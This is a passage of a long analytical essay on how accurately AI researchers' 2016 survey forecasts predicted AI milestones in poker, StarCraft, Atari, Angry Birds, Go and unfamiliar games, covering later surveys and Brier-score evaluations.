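All the poker forecasts were about heads-up (two-player) play. After Libratus won, The Christian Science Monitor still described humans as superior in games with more players. The betting odds therefore don't indicate when people expected a program to win at a table of six, let alone in a World Series tournament.

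If the poker milestone is read as heads-up play, the betting sites did little better than the surveyed researchers. In June 2016 the researchers gave a 10% chance that the milestone would be reached by June 2017. Seven months later the bookmakers knew that a match was about to start and who was playing, but they still gave the program no more than a 20% chance. Their question was also easier, since it didn't mention the World Series. A single match can't show that their odds were badly wrong, however. Chou's admission is better evidence that the professionals and their supporters had underrated the program.

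Whether the StarCraft forecasts were too early or too late depends more on what counts as success than on who made them. If success means beating a professional, Metaculus users and the fans who spoke of five to ten years expected it too late, while Brundage's forecast was on time. The surveyed researchers look worse by this standard, but they had been asked about a much harder task.

Forecasts of when AI would beat the best players were too early. Irpan and Korzekwa's respondents had seen AlphaStar win and knew far more about it than anyone could have in June 2016, yet their dates were no better than those of the researchers surveyed then. They had good evidence that DeepMind's methods worked, but not that the company would keep going until it beat the world champion. The researchers in 2016 were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to do the work, but Korzekwa asked when people would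 see the result in public, so DeepMind's decision to stop counts against his respondents' forecasts.

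## Did later surveys of researchers take the results into account?

A new group of machine learning researchers, surveyed in summer 2022, apparently did not take the poker results into account. They gave an even chance that AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although Pluribus had beaten professionals at a six-player table three years earlier. The 2016 group had given the same odds for 2019. The StarCraft date moved from 2021 to 2025, which is easier to defend because no program had met the full wording of that item. Most likely, few respondents had Pluribus in mind when they answered the poker question, and many chose a round number of years. If so, the 2016 group was probably somewhat lucky to get the year right.

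### The 2019 survey dropped both games

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a new survey sent to 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences. Most of the fieldwork took place in September and October 2019, and 296 people gave usable forecasts. The survey included 18 of the 2016 milestones but left out poker, because Zhang and colleagues considered it achieved. It also left out StarCraft, although they write that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players.

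They also changed the question, asking respondents when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would become feasible. Anyone can check whether a lab has announced a result, which avoids the guesswork about untried projects that makes the StarCraft forecast so hard to judge. However, the new forecasts also depend on whether any lab will attempt the milestone.

The change alone wouldn't have settled whether the poker milestone had been met, since someone would still have to decide what "well enough to win" means. But Zhang and colleagues removed similar phrases from other milestones. The 2016 survey required AI to compose a song "good enough to reach" the US Top 40, while the 2019 survey required the song to reach it. The same edit to the poker milestone would have required a program to win a World Series event, and the milestone would still be unmet.

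Zhang and colleagues also reanalysed the 2016 answers. The 2016 team had averaged the respondents' probability curves, whereas Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve from the median of the respondents' *k* values and the median of their *θ* values, which makes extreme answers matter less. On that curve, the chance of winning at poker reaches 50% in the middle of 2021, two years after Pluribus and about a year and a half later than the published aggregate median. The combined forecast of the same 37 people can therefore look nearly right or two years too late, depending on the method.

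Zhang and colleagues' tables also disagree with AI Impacts' StarCraft figures for the fixed-years group. AI Impacts gives median probabilities of 70%, 90% and 99% for 10, 20 and 50 years, the same as for poker, while Zhang and colleagues give 55%, 85% and 97%. Both sources list 24 StarCraft respondents in total, so missing answers don't seem to explain the difference, and AI Impacts may have copied the poker figures by mistake. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the fixed-years group did expect StarCraft to take longer than poker, and gave a 45% chance, not 30%, that it would still be out of reach in June 2026. That makes the lack of a win even less surprising.

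### The 2022 survey put StarCraft ahead of poker

AI Impacts repeated its survey between June and August 2022. According to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), about 4,271 researchers received it and 738 answered at least part of it. The questionnaire used the same poker and StarCraft items as in 2016, word for word, and the same definition of "feasible". It had no instructions for respondents who thought AI could already perform a task.

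AI Impacts released the anonymised answers, but its summary gives no dates for individual milestones. The 2022 dates in the table come from Alexander, who compared the two surveys. He lists 2020 as the 2016 survey's forecast for StarCraft, but both AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues give a median of five years, or 2021. The StarCraft date therefore moved by four years between the surveys, not the five in his table.

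| Survey | Even chance for poker | Even chance for StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 years (2019) | 5 years (2021) |
| 2019 | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2022 | 5 years (2027) | 3 years (2025) |

In 2016 researchers expected AI to meet the poker item before the StarCraft one. In 2022 they expected the reverse, although AI had come much closer to meeting the poker item. This may be because more of them had heard of AlphaStar than of Pluribus, but a difference of two years could also be due to chance. In 2016, the middle half of the estimates for when AI would have an even chance of meeting the poker item already ranged from two to five years.

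The 2022 forecast for StarCraft now looks too early if only public success counts. Its median date passed in mid-2025, and the extra year for feasibility ended in mid-2026, without a known success. If skill at six-player poker is enough, the poker forecast was already badly out of date when respondents made it, but it can't be judged yet if a program has to win a tournament.

### The 2023 survey found little change

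In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part in a third AI Impacts survey, which covered six publication venues instead of two. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report about 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks, far more than in 2016. They kept all 32 original milestones, whether or not they believed AI had achieved them.

The paper shows the new dates for poker and StarCraft only on a chart, but an appendix compares the 2022 and 2023 answers to the fixed-probability question, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The expected date moved about one year earlier for poker (95% confidence interval from 1.4 years later to 3.5 years earlier) and about half a year later for StarCraft (from 1.8 years later to 0.9 years earlier), but neither change is statistically significant.

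Respondents to the 2022 survey had put poker about five years away. Even if that forecast had shortened by 3.5 years, poker would probably still have been more than a year away in late 2023, four years after Pluribus. This larger survey therefore makes it less likely that the 2022 result was due to who happened to answer.

Forecasts for other tasks did change. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the expected dates for the 32 milestones moved one year earlier on average. In the appendix's comparison, the forecast for writing a bestseller moved about six years earlier, and the forecast for answering questions that have no definite answer moved about five. Researchers seem quite willing to revise their forecasts after a well-known breakthrough.

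### Did respondents think poker was still unsolved?

Some respondents may have known about Pluribus and still thought that the poker milestone lay ahead, because it had never played in a tournament.

Researchers surveyed in 2022 who gave a future date for the StarCraft item were not overlooking AlphaStar's results, because AlphaStar had not met the item's full wording.

This explanation is weaker for poker, because the survey asked about feasibility and Pluribus had been cheap to train. A respondent who knew this would have had to believe that a well-funded lab probably couldn't turn Pluribus into a strong tournament player until 2027. That view is defensible, especially if the item covers every form of poker in the series, but it seems unlikely that the typical respondent held it.

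A literal reading also doesn't explain similar answers about other tasks. Alexander counts grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects and writing simple Python programs as milestones that AI reached in 2021, before the survey. The 2022 respondents gave 2025 for both. Neither task requires a program to enter a tournament, although people can disagree about whether the 2021 systems were good enough.

### Was it a trick question?

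The questionnaire asked "How many years until" each task would be feasible, which implies that none was feasible yet, so a respondent who remembered Pluribus might have assumed that the question meant something harder. Alexander considers this objection but points out that respondents could answer zero, as a few did. In 2016, at least one person had answered zero for poker, even for a 90% chance of feasibility.

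He also compared poker with five milestones that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed, according to the judges he relied on. AI had not yet achieved these when respondents answered, so nobody could have mistaken them for trick questions. The respondents expected them to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Their five-year forecast for poker was therefore normal for a task they believed AI couldn't do yet.

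The comparison shows that the poker date can be explained without assuming the question was misleading. It doesn't rule out that some respondents were misled, because a confused respondent and one who had never heard of Pluribus might both write "five". The fixed-years question would be a better test, because someone who thought AI could already do the task could enter 100% three times. If the typical answer to that question for ten years was well below 100%, the wording of the other question would be a poor explanation for the poker date. The AI Impacts summary doesn't give this figure.

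### Did they know about Pluribus?

None of these surveys asked respondents whether they had heard of Pluribus or AlphaStar. Most respondents did not specialise in games, and they had little time to look anything up. AI Impacts estimated that the whole 2022 survey would take around 15 minutes.

Even people who studied the milestones closely made mistakes about them. Zhang and colleagues describe AlphaStar as using video input, which it did not. They also say that the top 0.15% of players on the European server was roughly 1,000 people, but with about 90,000 ranked players, it was about 135. If researchers who ran a survey about AI progress could get details of a famous result wrong, many respondents could easily have missed a poker result altogether.

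Respondents to the 2019 survey gave an even chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by 2024. In March 2020, about half a year after most of them had answered, DeepMind announced a program that did so. That error is more forgivable than missing a published result, but it suggests that the typical respondent didn't know how close the leading labs were.

Not knowing about Pluribus would explain why respondents thought the task was still open, but not why they expected it to take five years.

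### A customary number of years

Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number that sounds right for a task of that difficulty. He compares this to Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that people tend to predict transformative AI about 30 years away, whenever they make the forecast. On this account, a researcher who thinks a task is hard but not impossible might say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022, moving the predicted date from 2022 to 2028 without having learned anything new.

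Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates for the 32 milestones moved later by a median of three years. That is halfway between the zero years expected if respondents had kept the same calendar dates and the six expected if they had always named the same number of years ahead.

Alexander's table contains another sign of this habit. In 2022, exactly half of the milestones had a median of five years, including winning at poker, folding laundry and matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. Another six had a median of ten. These tasks have little in common, so careful thought about each is unlikely to have led to the same number so often.

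For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also contacted the 2016 respondents again. Among those who got fixed-probability questions, the expected waits for milestones were longer in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04). Someone whose predicted date had not changed would have given a wait about three years shorter. But a different test found no significant change, and the 2019 survey's new wording could have lengthened the answers, since labs need time to achieve and announce something that is already feasible.

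Respondents do change their numbers between surveys, however. For eight milestones, the median predicted wait fell from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, and the predicted date for the Putnam milestone moved 24 years earlier. In the 2019 survey, 13 of the 18 repeated milestones had earlier dates than in 2016, even though the new question set a higher bar. Respondents seem to shorten the wait they customarily give when AI as a whole is doing well.

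Alexander's explanation doesn't fit poker well. Poker's predicted date moved eight years later over six years, more than any other milestone's, because the expected wait grew from three years to five. Habit alone would have kept the wait at three. Poker may have been more familiar to researchers in 2016, soon after Claudico's match and conference demonstration. By 2022 the leading poker researchers had moved on to other work, and people who no longer heard about poker may have given it the same five years as everything else.

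Most respondents therefore probably didn't think of Pluribus and gave the answer they would give for any moderately hard task. Others who read the question literally or were confused by it may have pushed the date in the same direction.

### Was the 2016 poker forecast skill or luck?

A commenter on Levermore's article, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, called the 2022 answers "total garbage" and concluded that the experts had probably done well in 2016 only by luck. That goes a little too far, because the two forecasts came mostly from different people. Alexander reports that only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. AI Impacts gave returning respondents the same questions again, but only about one in ten of the 2016 respondents had been asked about poker, which leaves perhaps five people whose answers could be compared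 directly.

How much we can learn about 2016 from the 2022 result depends on why the forecast date moved later. If the question misled people who knew about Pluribus, we can learn almost nothing, because nobody in 2016 could have been confused in that way.

Respondents in 2016 and 2022 read the same sentence, so if the 2022 group was waiting for a program to win a tournament, the 2016 group probably was too. In that case the 2016 forecast was not a success. Unless researchers had started to read the item differently, we can't credit the 2016 group with predicting Pluribus and also excuse the 2022 group because Pluribus didn't count.

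If the later respondents didn't know about the result or answered out of habit, luck would be a more important explanation for the accuracy of the 2016 forecast. A group that overlooks a three-year-old result probably isn't following the field closely enough to predict the year of the next one. The 2016 respondents came from the same kind of conferences and had just as little time to think. If they also mostly chose a small round number, their three-year forecast looked like foresight only because of when Pluribus happened to arrive.

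But habit doesn't fully explain the 2016 forecast. On the fixed-probability question, poker had the earliest 50% date of all 32 milestones, and in Alexander's table it is also the first that AI achieved. Respondents who gave every moderately hard task the same number would not have singled it out. They did worse on Angry Birds, where they expected AI to beat the best players only a year after poker, and it still hadn't when Alexander wrote in 2023. Still, they seem to have recognised that poker was close, though they probably couldn't tell whether it would take two years or five.

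## How well do the 2016 forecasts score?

In 2023 Levermore scored the survey's forecasts for all 32 milestones and found them slightly more accurate than answering 50% every time. The poker forecast scored almost perfectly because he counted that milestone as met. The StarCraft forecast got a middling score, and would have got the same score whatever AlphaStar had achieved. Some respondents were asked for probabilities ten years ahead, and their forecasts can now be scored too because the ten years ended in June 2026. Those scores range from very good to very bad, depending on how one interprets the poker and StarCraft milestones.

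### The Brier score

Levermore used the Brier score, the measure that Brundage applied to his own forecasts. For *N* forecasts, this average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes is

B = [(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *o*<sub>1</sub>)² + (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *o*<sub>2</sub>)² + … + (*p*<sub>*N*</sub> − *o*<sub>*N*</sub>)²] / *N*

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability given to the first event, and *o*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Giving 90% to something that happens adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum, and giving 90% to something that doesn't happen adds 0.9² = 0.81. Picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

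Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If someone thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 90%, it is worse, at 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. As the 0.21 shows, even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right shouldn't expect a score near zero.

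### How Levermore scored the survey

Levermore used the median answers to the fixed-probability question to estimate the chance the researchers had given each milestone of being feasible within five and a half years. They had named only three dates per milestone, one for each probability, so he used the highest probability whose date fell within that period. For example, the researchers gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he counted their forecast as 10%. He also used 10% for the few milestones whose 10% date was more than five and a half years away.

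The table applies this rule to his published list of verdicts.

| Forecast counted as | Milestones | Judged met | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21, which matches his published score. Most of the 6.80 comes from six milestones that he judged AI had reached, though the researchers had given each only a small chance. None of the six involved beating people at a game.

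### What poker and StarCraft contributed

Poker is the only milestone in the 90% row. It added 0.01 because Levermore judged it met. If he had required a program to win a tournament, it would have added 0.81, and the overall score would have been 0.24. Poker barely qualified for that row, because its 90% date was exactly five and a half years after the survey. With a cutoff one month earlier, it would have counted as 50% and added 0.25 whether or not it was judged met.

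The StarCraft forecast gave a 50% chance of success within five years and a 90% chance within ten, so it counted as a 50% forecast. A 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the dispute over whether AlphaStar had beaten "the best" players did not affect the score.

An edit note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is consistent with this. It reports that Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and one other milestone, and that the overall score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The other milestone, which was about explaining a program's moves in a game, accounts for the whole rise. Levermore changed it from unmet to met. The researchers had given it only a 10% chance, so its contribution went from 0.01 to 0.81.

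With a finer scoring method, the score would depend slightly on whether AI met the StarCraft milestone. A straight line between the 50% and 90% dates gives a forecast of 54% at five and a half years. That would add 0.21 to the score if AI had met the milestone and 0.29 if it hadn't.

### Would earlier or later dates have scored better?

Levermore moved all the researchers' dates and scored the results to test whether they had been too early or too late in general. He also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones to see whether the researchers had known which tasks would come first. The last column of the table shows each score recalculated from his verdicts and rounding rule.

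| Forecasts | Published score | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| All dates 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled among milestones | 0.31 | 0.27 |

It isn't clear why the published scores for the moved dates are higher than the recalculated ones. The researchers' own dates do better in both columns, but the recalculated differences are small enough that changing one or two verdicts could affect the comparison.

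The comparison depends on the verdicts for poker and StarCraft. If a program has to win a tournament to meet the poker milestone, the researchers' score rises to 0.24. The score for dates 1.5 times later stays at 0.24, because those dates put poker at 50%, so the two sets of forecasts would be about equally good. The StarCraft verdict doesn't affect the researchers' score, but the later dates put StarCraft at 10%. If Levermore had kept his original verdict that AI had met that milestone, the later dates would have scored 0.27. He judged poker generously and StarCraft strictly, so the researchers' lead is smaller than if he had judged both generously and larger than if he had judged both strictly.

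The shuffled score of 0.31 comes from a single random shuffle and is worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is 0.27. About one shuffle in nine would have scored at least as well as the researchers. Levermore's conclusion that the researchers were somewhat accurate about which areas would progress fastest is probably right, but the evidence for it is weak.

The researchers' advantage looks even smaller next to a forecaster who knew that AI would reach ten of the 32 milestones but not which ones. Giving every milestone a 31% chance would have scored between 0.21 and 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. The comparison isn't fair, because nobody could have known the total in 2016. But the researchers came close to it, since interpolating linearly between their answers gives an expected total of about nine milestones. Their good score seems to come at least as much from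 that estimate as from knowing which tasks were easy.

Online forecasters have done about as well on other questions. Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 for its yes-or-no questions about AI, and rejected the suggestion that this was close to a coin flip. A score close to 0.21 doesn't mean the two groups were equally skilled, because some questions are much harder than others, and Metaculus users can update their answers as news arrives.

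### The ten-year answers

Levermore left out the half of the sample that got fixed-years questions, because none of the dates in those questions had arrived by 2023. The first date has now passed, and the median forecast for it was 70% for both games, according to AI Impacts. The other half of the sample gave StarCraft a 90% chance by the same date and poker at least 90%, so the table uses 90% for both games.

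| Reading | Publicly achieved by June 2026? | Score for 70% | Score for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker: beat top professionals heads-up | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Poker: beat top professionals at a table of six | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Poker: win a World Series tournament | None known | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| StarCraft: beat a professional | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| StarCraft: beat the very best players at least half the time | None established | 0.49 | 0.81 |
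| StarCraft: do the same from a video of the screen | None known | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The wording best fits a six-player table for poker and the full item, including the video, for StarCraft. On those readings, the 70% answers score 0.29 on average and the 90% answers score 0.41. Both are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% for both games. The fixed-years group did better because it was less confident about StarCraft.

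The group's lead is larger if its median forecast for StarCraft was really 55%, as Zhang and colleagues report. A 55% forecast for something that didn't happen scores 0.30, which would lower the group's average for the two games to 0.20. The group would then have beaten the 50% forecaster instead of losing to them.

The verdicts of "none" are also slightly premature, because the extra year for feasibility runs until June 2027. If a program playing from the screen beat the StarCraft champions next spring, the 90% forecast's score would go from one of the worst in the table to one of the best.

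### Scoring tasks that nobody attempted

The larger difficulty is that the respondents were asked what a top lab could do, not what labs would do in public. No lab seems to have seriously tried to win a World Series of Poker tournament or, since 2019, to beat the StarCraft champions. Levermore acknowledges that counting only public achievements probably makes his total too low.

One way to handle this is to score each forecast against a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a top lab could have met the full StarCraft item by June 2026. The expected score for the 90% forecast is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for the 70% forecast. The 90% forecast scores better only if the chance is above 80%, so a reader should rate the more confident group higher only if they are fairly sure that the champions went unbeaten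 because labs lost interest.

Recent evidence does little to settle the question. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave language models one hour each to write a bot for Brood War, the older StarCraft game. The best model's bots won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written bots. So a general-purpose model can't produce a strong StarCraft player on request in an hour. But an hour of one model's time is much less than a year's work by a leading lab, and the test didn't use StarCraft II.

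Verdicts on the other milestones are also uncertain. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) thought it more likely than not that AI could already beat professional testers at all Atari games. Levermore marked that milestone as unmet three years later. Changing that one verdict would raise the overall score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 milestones had been met. If 15 had been met, and the five he had missed were all in the group he counted as 10%, the researchers' score would be 0.34, worse than random guessing. If 7 had been met, and the three he had wrongly counted were in that same group, the score would be 0.14. The second decimal of 0.21 therefore means very little, and even the claim that the researchers beat random guessing depends on his judgement calls.

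### Rounding and medians

Levermore worried that rounding down penalised the researchers unfairly by making them look more doubtful than they were. It does distort individual forecasts. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing telephone banking within six years. Levermore's cutoff fell six months short of that, so the forecast counted as 10%. Linear interpolation between their answers gives 43%.

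The distortions largely cancel out, however, and the overall score with straight lines for all 32 milestones is 0.22, very slightly worse than with rounding. Straight lines give higher probabilities, which improve the score on tasks that AI mastered and worsen it on those it didn't. Rounding matters more for judging whether the low forecasts were too low, because it makes the underestimate of progress look larger. Six of the 24 milestones counted as 10% were met, or 25%. With straight lines, those 24 forecasts average 17%, so the researchers expected about four successes.

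Using medians makes the typical respondent look more accurate than they were. For example, if three people give an event chances of 40%, 70% and 95%, the median is 70%, which scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Their individual scores average 0.15 and 0.52, so the median does better than the average person either way. This is a good reason to combine forecasts, but it means that a score of 0.21 measures the group's median forecast, not how well a single researcher would typically do.

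The effect can be large when experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in its experts' AI forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. The published medians for the two games can't show how many of the 2016 respondents were close.

### Two games are too few

Even if everyone agreed on the verdicts, poker and StarCraft would be too few cases to show whether the researchers' probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. On the readings that best fit the wording, one of the two happened. If the outcomes were independent and each had a 70% chance, the probability of exactly one success was 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If each had a 50% chance, it was 50%, so the result hardly helps distinguish 70% from 50%. It is weak evidence against 90%,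 which would give exactly one success 18% of the time.

The direction of the errors is no more informative. The researchers' 50% dates were both too late under the easiest readings and both too early under the most literal ones. Neither result would be surprising from an unbiased forecaster, whose median dates for two independent events will both be too late a quarter of the time and both too early another quarter.

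The errors in the poker and StarCraft forecasts probably weren't independent, since both dates depended on general progress in machine learning and on a few labs' interest in games. If the two errors followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, an unbiased forecaster would miss both dates in the same direction two-thirds of the time.

Very large misses would be stronger evidence. On the most literal readings, the dates by which the forecasts gave a 90% chance of success have passed for both games without a public success. A well-calibrated forecaster should miss both such dates in only one of a hundred pairs of independent events. But these two misses seem to share a cause. After 2019, labs largely lost interest in beating the top human players at either game, and the respondents had been told to ignore such choices.

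If we look only at whether each date was too early or too late, we need at least six independent events to make a convincing case for bias. An unbiased forecaster would miss all six in the same direction about 3% of the time.

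## Did the same researchers misjudge other games in the same direction?

The survey's other game forecasts err in both directions. The researchers gave AI an even chance of mastering all Atari games by June 2026, but DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the usual human baseline on 57 of them in March 2020. They expected success at Angry Birds by June 2020, but there is still no public sign of it. Most of the remaining forecasts look too early so far, though few developers seem to have worked on those tasks.

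Besides poker and StarCraft, five items were about playing games. The table gives the fixed-probability group's dates and the fixed-years group's ten-year probability, both from AI Impacts. "Too early" means no public success is known.

| Task | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Chance by June 2026 (fixed-years group) | Position in December 2026 | The 50% date was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | June 2018, June 2020, June 2022 | 90% | No known success | At least six years too early |
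| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | June 2021, June 2026, June 2031 | 50% | Agent57 beat the baseline on 57 games in March 2020 | Six years too late, if 57 games are enough |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | June 2018, June 2021, June 2026 | 40% | No known success | At least five years too early |
| Beat the best Go players after training on as many games as they have played | December 2019, December 2024, December 2035 | 10% | No known success | About two years too early so far |
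| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | June 2021, June 2026, June 2031 | 25% | Partial success | Not yet clear |

### Atari

The main Atari item required a program to outperform professional game testers without any game-specific knowledge. The questionnaire said that some games, such as Frostbite, require planning and had caused problems for earlier programs. It also said that the original deep Q-network, DeepMind's first well-known Atari program, beat professional testers at 47% of the games after hundreds of hours of play.

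Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games that researchers normally use, more than a year before the survey's 10% date. The task met the survey's definition of feasible by about March 2019, seven years before the 50% date.

Grace compared this result with the wording of the item. Professional testers provided the human baseline for at least 49 of the 57 games, and Agent57 didn't seem to rely on game-specific knowledge. It was harder to judge whether 57 games could count as "all", since the Atari 2600 console alone has hundreds.

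Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 games at random from 123 that met practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode, so results on those 50 are good evidence about the rest. If six of the 123 games had been beyond Agent57, a random draw of 50 would have missed all six only about 4% of the time.

However, researchers had by then spent about eight years developing programs on these same games, so their methods might work less well on others. Grace thought that a lab could probably close any such gap within a year, and that the task was more likely than not already feasible.

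Levermore, who counted only public achievements, still marked the Atari milestone as unmet in 2023, and nobody seems to have tested a program on every Atari game. But Grace has the better argument about what was feasible. Even if Levermore's verdict still holds, the 50% date passed only six months ago, so the forecast can't be too early by much.

The 20-minute item tests how fast a program learns. Levermore marked it as unmet too, and no later result clearly meets it. Researchers who study fast learning on Atari usually allow about two hours of play, so a program may be able to meet the 20-minute limit without anyone having checked.

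### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to launch birds at towers of blocks and try to hit the targets inside. When Alexander reviewed the survey in 2023, Angry Birds was the only milestone AI had missed among those the researchers had been 90% sure it would reach by then.

Since 2012, an annual Angry Birds contest for AI programs has had the same goal as the survey item. TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* reported that humans were still undefeated in 2017. *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the contest's website as saying that none of the best programs came close to good human players, and that no deep-learning program had reached the semi-finals.

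General-purpose models didn't do much better. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu et al., 2025) gave models a screenshot and asked them to choose the angle and power of each shot. The best model solved 14 of 34 levels, compared with 22 for a human player and 6 for a program that acted at random. The models had no special training on the game, and much stronger ones have come out since, so these results are weak evidence of what a lab could achieve today.

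Online forecasters also expected AI to win sooner. SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050's StarCraft question on Metaculus links to one about Angry Birds, where 41 forecasters gave a median date of May 2026. The middle half of their forecasts extended to November 2027, so the forecast could still prove reasonable.

Perhaps AI hasn't won because no leading lab seems to have entered the contest. Small teams could do well in it. According to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High*, a team of its students came second in 2018.

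But lack of interest is probably not the whole explanation. Contestants worked on the game for at least a decade, and university teams had been enough to beat professionals at heads-up poker. Angry Birds is also harder for a program than it looks. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* explains that contest programs receive only screenshots and have no access to the game's physics. They have to predict how a tower will fall, whereas a Go program knows exactly how each move will change the board. *The angry birds AI competition*, by Renz, Ge and colleagues, compares the abilities this takes with those people use to deal with the physical world.

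Most contest programs looked for a good shot with the current bird and did not plan for the next one. Xu and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their models, which failed to work out how one bird's impact would change the structure for the next bird.

A well-funded lab might have solved this by building a copy of the game and letting a program practise millions of shots, so the forecast could be right about what was feasible by 2022. Still, the small teams fell so far short that 90% was probably too confident.

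### Go with less practice

The Go item described a program that learns from about as many games as a human champion plays. By the questionnaire's estimate, Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo had played a hundred million against itself.

The fixed-probability half of the sample gave an even chance of success by December 2024, but the fixed-years half gave only 10% by June 2026 and 60% within 50 years. Levermore marked the item as unmet in 2023, and there is no sign of a success since. The fixed-probability group's date was too early by the public record, and the other group's doubts look justified so far.

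Developers have little reason to limit practice games, because a program can play against itself with few resources. For example, the program Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion at Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, more than the estimate for AlphaGo.

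### Unfamiliar games

The item about a random computer game is the hardest to judge because AI improved so quickly during 2026. The program may train on other games, but it gets less than ten minutes with a new game that may be difficult.

Early in the year, models were far from this. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) made simplified versions of 100 popular games and had 106 people and seven models play them for two minutes each. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. That figure is a geometric mean, which a few very low scores can reduce sharply. A model that reached a quarter of the human median on two-thirds of the games and almost nothing on the rest would get about the same result. The actual results were roughly like that, since the models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games.

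Models then improved on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without rules or a stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people need on their first try. The best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

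In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also reported that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize revised five of its figures after publishing them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, so the 96% may have changed.

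Constantin attributes the high score to the harness in the title, but this matters little for the survey item because a lab may build a good harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special setup by December.

A more serious problem is that ARC-AGI-3 games aren't a random selection of computer games. They have simple graphics and wait for the player to move, whereas a randomly chosen game might be a fast shooter or a long strategy game. Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of games, but with models that are now out of date. The definition of feasible allows an extra year, so if a program passes a broad test by June 2027, the fixed-probability group's 50% date will have been about right.

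### Does the choice of targets explain the results?

The researchers' sense of difficulty poorly predicted which games AI would master. They expected AI to master poker first, Angry Birds second, and all Atari games among the last. But AI has yet to master Angry Birds, and Agent57, the Atari system, came only eight months after Pluribus, the poker system.

Developers' choice of what to work on fits the results better. The Atari games were a standard test for many years, and DeepMind kept working on them until it had passed the baseline on every one. Developers stopped working on poker after the six-player game and on StarCraft after reaching Grandmaster rank, and the stricter versions of both milestones are still unmet.

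But developers prefer games they think they can beat, so some of the apparent effect of their attention is really an effect of difficulty. For example, nobody seems to have tried hard to meet the Go item's target of beating champions after only 50,000 practice games, but one reason may be that it looked too difficult.

Stratego, which wasn't in the survey, suggests that a smaller group with a better idea can succeed at a game after a leading lab has lost interest in it. DeepMind introduced a Stratego program in 2022, but a team from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU and Stanford beat the champion in 2026, by 15 games to 1 with four draws. Slashdot attributes the win mainly to a second neural network that estimated what the opponent's hidden pieces were.

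Which games developers chose to work on probably explains the results better than the researchers' estimates of difficulty do, but this explanation can also be used to excuse any forecast that was too early. It is most convincing for poker and StarCraft, where there is evidence that developers stopped trying, and less convincing for Angry Birds, where teams kept trying and did badly.

### Do the game forecasts lean one way?

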